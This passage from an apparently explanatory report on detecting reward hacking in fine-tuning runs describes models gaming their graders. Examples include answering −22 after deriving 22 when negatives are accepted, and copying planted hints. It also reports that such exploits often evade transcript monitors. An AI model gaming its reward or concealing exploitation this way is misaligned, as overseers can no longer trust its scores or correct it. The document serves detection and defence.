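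The 325 coding runs that Deng and colleagues collected come closer, because they have rewards and exploit labels at every step, and the team plans to release them. Someone could use them to count how often reward jumps when exploitation begins. They would be less useful for measuring false alarms, because every run's environment had a loophole. The count would also depend on how exploits are labeled. In one of the two environments, Deng and colleagues label a program an exploit only if it passes the examples in the prompt and fails every other test, so a program that passes a single hidden test by luck is not labeled an exploit.

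Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models in pairs, one with a loophole and one without. This is a good design for measuring false alarms, but they call a model "hacking" only once its reward exceeds that of the model trained without the loophole. Using these runs to test whether a high reward reveals exploitation would be circular, because the label already depends on reward.

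Any such study would have to cover many different jobs, because Moya and colleagues proved that exploits of a single grader can't be detected from the training record alone. A signature can still do better than chance across jobs, since exploitable graders and sound ones tend to produce different curves, but nobody has yet systematically collected results from many jobs.

### Exploits that produce ordinary curves

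In the simplest documented cases where the signatures miss exploitation, the model already uses the exploit before training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that such an exploit need not show the usual pattern of rising reward and falling quality. Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw this on programming tasks where the prompt contained the solution and told the model not to use it. The model was already copying the solution at the earliest checkpoints they examined.

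Suppose the untrained model uses an exploit in 40% of its answers and solves half of the remaining tasks honestly. Its reward starts at 0.70. If training raises the exploit's share to 60%, the reward rises to 0.80, an unremarkable gain, while the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 20%. Tracking how the gap between the reward and an independent measure changes during training also understates the problem, because the gap is already 0.40 at step 0 and grows only to 0.60. The customer has to read some of the untrained model's answers to catch this.

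Other exploits spread too slowly to cause a jump. In the programming experiment by Wang, Pham and colleagues, which also planted solutions in the prompts, the share of exploiting responses reached 81% by step 300, an average rise of about 0.27 percentage points per step. Even if all of these responses would otherwise have failed, the average rewards of two neighbouring five-step windows would differ by only about 1.4 points, less than the standard error of about 4 points for such a difference in the earlier example. Exploitation spread much faster on maths problems with planted answers, reaching 92% within 20 steps.

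The difficulty of the exploit probably explains some of this difference. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the planted answer as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. With the plain answer in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each additional operation slowed the rise in reward, but every run ended close to 1.0. An exploit that is harder to use can therefore produce the gradual curve expected from a model learning a skill.

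Exploitation can also begin in the middle of real learning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a run in which the share of answers passing the training check climbed to 0.86, while the share passing a stricter check rose to 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Solutions that passed both checks dominated at first, followed by genuine but incomplete ones that passed only the training check. Outright exploits spread to about 65% of answers over the last sixty steps. By the end, at least 74% of answers passed the training check and failed the stricter one, so roughly a tenth of all answers were probably incomplete attempts rather than exploits. A customer who saw only the training check would have seen the reward keep rising after the model had started to get worse.

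Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for this turning point. Let p be the reward from a pass/fail grader and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Correctness falls while reward rises when

`p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)`

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained from more acceptances. For example, if the reward is 0.60 and 10% of accepted answers exploit the grader, a 2-point rise in reward adds about 1.8 points of correctness. If the exploit share rises by 1 point, the model loses 0.6 points and still improves overall. If the share rises by 4 points, it loses 2.4 points and its correctness falls overall. Moya and colleagues also show that exploits contribute to the training gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training can reinforce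 them more as they become more common.

### Normal answers reached by a shortcut

Reading the answers may not help if the exploit leaves no trace in the text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues call this implicit reward hacking. In one of their experiments, the maths grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In one response, the model worked through an equation, concluded that n was 22, and then answered −22. In the experiments with an answer planted as a hint, a model would make an error, get a different number, and then "correct" itself to match the hint.

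*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes such cases to information the grader discards. A grader that checks only the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, so the reward does not favor the proof.

The usual training metrics don't reveal implicit exploitation either. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model rose similarly in the exploiting run and its clean counterpart, and that reasoning length didn't distinguish the two runs. Comparing answers across prompts would catch the negative-number exploit if the customer thought to count minus signs, but it would miss a copied hint because each problem has a different hint.

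### Detectors that read the transcripts

Any customer who can see the answers can have a language model check them for exploits, without access to the trained model's internals. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 labelled transcripts from six public datasets. AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest transcripts and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

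Gemini's overall accuracy was 93.4%. If about half of the transcripts were exploits, it caught roughly 89% of them. It should flag about 28 of 100 answers from a model that exploits its grader 30% of the time, compared with about 2 of 100 from an honest model. That difference makes the exploiting run easy to identify, even though some individual flags are wrong. If only 1% of answers are exploits, however, most flags will be false alarms.

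On long transcripts in which a model uses tools over many turns, the detection rates of the four strongest detectors with complete results were 25 to 28 percentage points lower than elsewhere, although Quan and colleagues point out that these datasets also differ in other ways. Implicit exploitation is even harder to detect. On the programming tasks with planted solutions, a 32-billion-parameter monitor had an F1 score below 0.1. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

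A separate model's internal features can also help find transcript patterns that nobody thought to look for. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran transcripts of a model learning the board game Diplomacy through Gemma 3, an open model, and recorded which of its features became more or less active during training. They then grouped related features into hypotheses about how the play had changed. Giving a language model one of these hypotheses significantly improved its ability to distinguish early transcripts from late ones in 26 of 29 cases, compared with 3 of 14 for hypotheses that another model had written from summaries of the games.

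Yan and colleagues report reward hacking in which a rewarded behaviour spread to similar actions that earned nothing. Under the definition used for hosted graders, those unrewarded actions aren't exploitation, because they don't raise the reward. The method is still useful for suggesting what to read, but its detection rate for exploits hasn't been measured.

### Detectors that measure effort or internal states

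Wang, Joshi and colleagues look for implicit exploits by measuring how early in its reasoning a model could already have earned the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and grade the answers. For maths they draw five answers at each cut. They then plot the average reward against the fraction of reasoning completed and take the area under the curve. The area might be 0.9 for a model that copies a hint and earns 0.9 at every cut, but perhaps 0.1 for a model that needs its reasoning and earns almost nothing until the last fifth. They count a response as an exploit when its area exceeds the untrained model's average.

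On maths problems with planted answers, this method reached an F1 close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning. On programming it scored about 0.6. When only part of the training data had a loophole, it still scored above 0.8 soon after exploitation began, and sorting responses by their scores helped another model identify the loophole. But the threshold comes from the untrained model, so the method is less sensitive if that model already exploits the grader. It also suits tasks that need extended reasoning better than multiple-choice questions, where an honest model may know the answer early and write its reasoning afterwards.

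Wang, Pham and colleagues compute a gradient fingerprint for each response by calculating how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. They do this only for small add-on matrices in five layers and compress the result to 1,024 numbers. A standard algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a strong language model uses the 16 most typical responses from each to identify which cluster contains the exploits.

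The fingerprint method scored about 0.8 on both the programming tasks and the law school logic questions. The effort-based method scored about 0.6 on both, and a monitor reading the text scored about 0.1 on programming and 0.4 on logic. On maths, the fingerprint method detected exploits at the earliest checkpoints, when neither of the other methods scored above 0.53. It became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because its clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

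F1 scores are hard to compare between checkpoints because they depend on how common exploits are. A detector that flagged every response would score 0.67 if half were exploits and 0.88 if 78% were, the share the logic run had reached by step 30. A score of 0.8 is therefore much better evidence that a detector works if it comes from early in a run rather than late.

Wang, Tian and colleagues cover measures of internal states, including the Cluster Separation Index, which is used to find groups of answers that lie far from the starting model's answers in a reward model's internal representation. A Python grader has no such representation, and a customer who uses GPT-4o as a grader cannot access the one inside that model.

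| Detector | Reported performance | What it needs | Open to customers of hosted services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading transcripts | AUROC 0.82 to 0.96; much weaker on implicit exploits | Answers, preferably with reasoning | Yes |
| Features of a separate open model | No detection rate for exploits | Transcripts and a machine to run the open model | Yes |
| Effort-based detection | F1 from about 0.6 to nearly 1.0 | Full reasoning, and a way to cut it off and force an answer | Only if the service allows both |
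| Gradient fingerprints | F1 about 0.8 | The trained model's weights | No, unless the customer can download them |
| Cluster Separation Index | Not comparable | Internal states of a reward model | No, if the grader is code or a closed model |

### How far a signature should move a belief

Without measured rates, a customer can only reason from plausible ones. As an illustration, suppose 10% of runs exploit their grader, and reward jumps suddenly in 60% of those runs and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 runs, 60 of the 100 that exploit the grader would show a jump, as would 180 of the 900 honest runs. A run with a jump would therefore have a 25% chance (60/240) of exploiting its grader. That is reason to look further, but not enough to conclude that the run is exploiting its grader.

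A fall in correctness on an independent measure is stronger evidence of exploitation than a jump in reward. If it appears in 50% of exploited runs and 3% of honest ones, then among 100 exploited and 900 honest runs, 50 exploited and 27 honest runs show it, so a run that shows it has about a 65% probability of being exploited. Verma's troubleshooting chart for training runs gives this sign similar priority. The chart has an entry for rising reward with falling evaluation scores, which directs the reader to check the reward's components and audit the model's behaviour, but it has no entry for a jump in reward.

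| Share of all runs that are exploited | Probability after a jump | Probability if there is no jump | Probability after a fall in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 65% |
| 30% | 56% | 18% | 88% |

The starting share matters as much as the signature, so a customer who has already found an exploit in the untrained model's answers should start well above 10%. The false-alarm rate also matters, and a low rate is hard to measure. With 3 false alarms in 100 honest runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and across that range the 65% in the example would vary from about 90% down to 40%.

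The same calculation is easier with odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. A jump is three times as common in exploited runs, so it multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. The fall in correctness multiplies the odds by about 17. If the two signs were independent, the customer could multiply the original odds by both factors to get 85%.

The signatures often aren't independent, however. Suppose that reward settles near the maximum in 50% of exploited runs and 15% of honest ones. Seeing this plateau raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to 27%. Reward near the maximum also forces within-group variance down, whether or not the run is honest. Low variance therefore occurs in 100% of exploited runs with a high plateau and 100% of honest runs with one. The ratio of these frequencies is 1, so observing low variance leaves the probability at 27%. A customer who multiplied the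 odds by the plateau's factor a second time would wrongly reach 55%.

Signatures can also overlap partially. An exploit that spreads rapidly to every prompt causes both a jump and a high plateau, but so does an easy skill that the model learns suddenly. If, among runs with a high plateau, a jump appears in 70% of those with exploitation and 35% of those without exploitation, it multiplies the odds of exploitation by 2 instead of 3.

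Watching for several signatures also produces more false alarms. If each of four signatures appeared independently in 20% of honest runs, a customer who stopped every run showing at least one would stop 59% of the honest runs.

### A constructed run

This hypothetical example uses these steps together. A customer fine-tuned a model on the security questionnaire task, with half of the reward coming from an exact check on the label and half from a model grader for the explanation. The customer paused the job at step 60, so they have a snapshot from that step as well as the final model.

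| | Step 0 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Explanation score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Reward | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The reward jumps by 0.11 between steps 60 and 70. Averaged over five steps on either side, the jump is nearly three standard errors, so it probably isn't noise. The grader's error counts haven't changed, which makes a formatting improvement unlikely. Splitting the prompts by difficulty doesn't help much, because an exploit would bring the explanation score on the hardest third to about 0.71 and a skill would bring it to about 0.67, a difference only slightly larger than the sampling error of about 0.03. With the illustrative rates, the probability of exploitation rises from 10% to 25%.

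The total reward levels off at 0.85, well below the maximum, but the explanation score reaches 0.96. The same grader gives expert-corrected explanations for 100 prompts an average score of only 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.03. If, among runs with a jump, the model's explanations outscore the corrected ones in 40% of runs with exploitation and 5% of runs without it, the probability of exploitation rises to 73%.

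The explanation scores for each prompt vary less than they did before. An average of 0.96 would cause that anyway, so the drop in variance doesn't change the probability of exploitation. The customer then removes text copied from the questions and compares explanations across prompts. One sentence, saying roughly that the policy addresses the requirement in full, appears in 71% of explanations, compared with 2% before training. It could be a harmless habit of style, but the customer now knows what to look for when reading the explanations.

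Since step 70, the explanation score has risen by 0.14 and the label score has fallen by 0.04. On 200 validation prompts, the standard error of that fall is about 0.02, so it may be chance rather than a real drop in correctness. A factor of 1.5 seems reasonable and brings the probability to 80%. The individual answers are stronger evidence, because explanations attached to wrong labels averaged 0.35 before training and now average 0.95. A good explanation should rarely support a wrong label, so the grader has probably stopped checking whether the explanation fits the question.

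At 80%, it is worth paying an expert to check. The customer mixes explanations from steps 0, 60 and 150 for the same 100 prompts, hides which step each came from, and has the expert rate them. The average ratings are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.51, respectively. The explanations improved over the first 60 steps and then lost most of that gain, while the grader's score rose from 0.60 to 0.96. The customer discards the final model and keeps the snapshot from step 60. The next grader gives credit only to explanations that support the correct label and cite a relevant passage, and the customer tests it on the saved answers from step 150 before starting another job.

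The measurement that decided the matter was different for each signature, and none of them was the curve itself:

| Signature | Exploit that causes it | Benign cause | Measurement that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in reward | One exploit works on many prompts and spreads quickly | Correct format, a skill learned suddenly, easier prompts, a repaired grader | Gains on the same prompts, split by difficulty; grader error counts; answers from both sides of the jump |
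| Reward that settles near the grader's maximum | Answers pass even where the reference is wrong | An easy task with sound references, or memorised training prompts | The grader's score for expert-corrected answers; the pass rate on prompts with wrong references |
| Shrinking variance across samples | The model gives one winning answer to every prompt | A high success rate, or the usual fall in entropy | How often answers to different prompts match, compared with how often their references match |
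| Sub-scores that move apart in a weighted multi-grader | The model collects points from a flawed sub-score | An easier sub-score rises first, or the weights reward a trade-off | Change in correctness on the same prompts; a strict check with zero weight; the answers that gained most |
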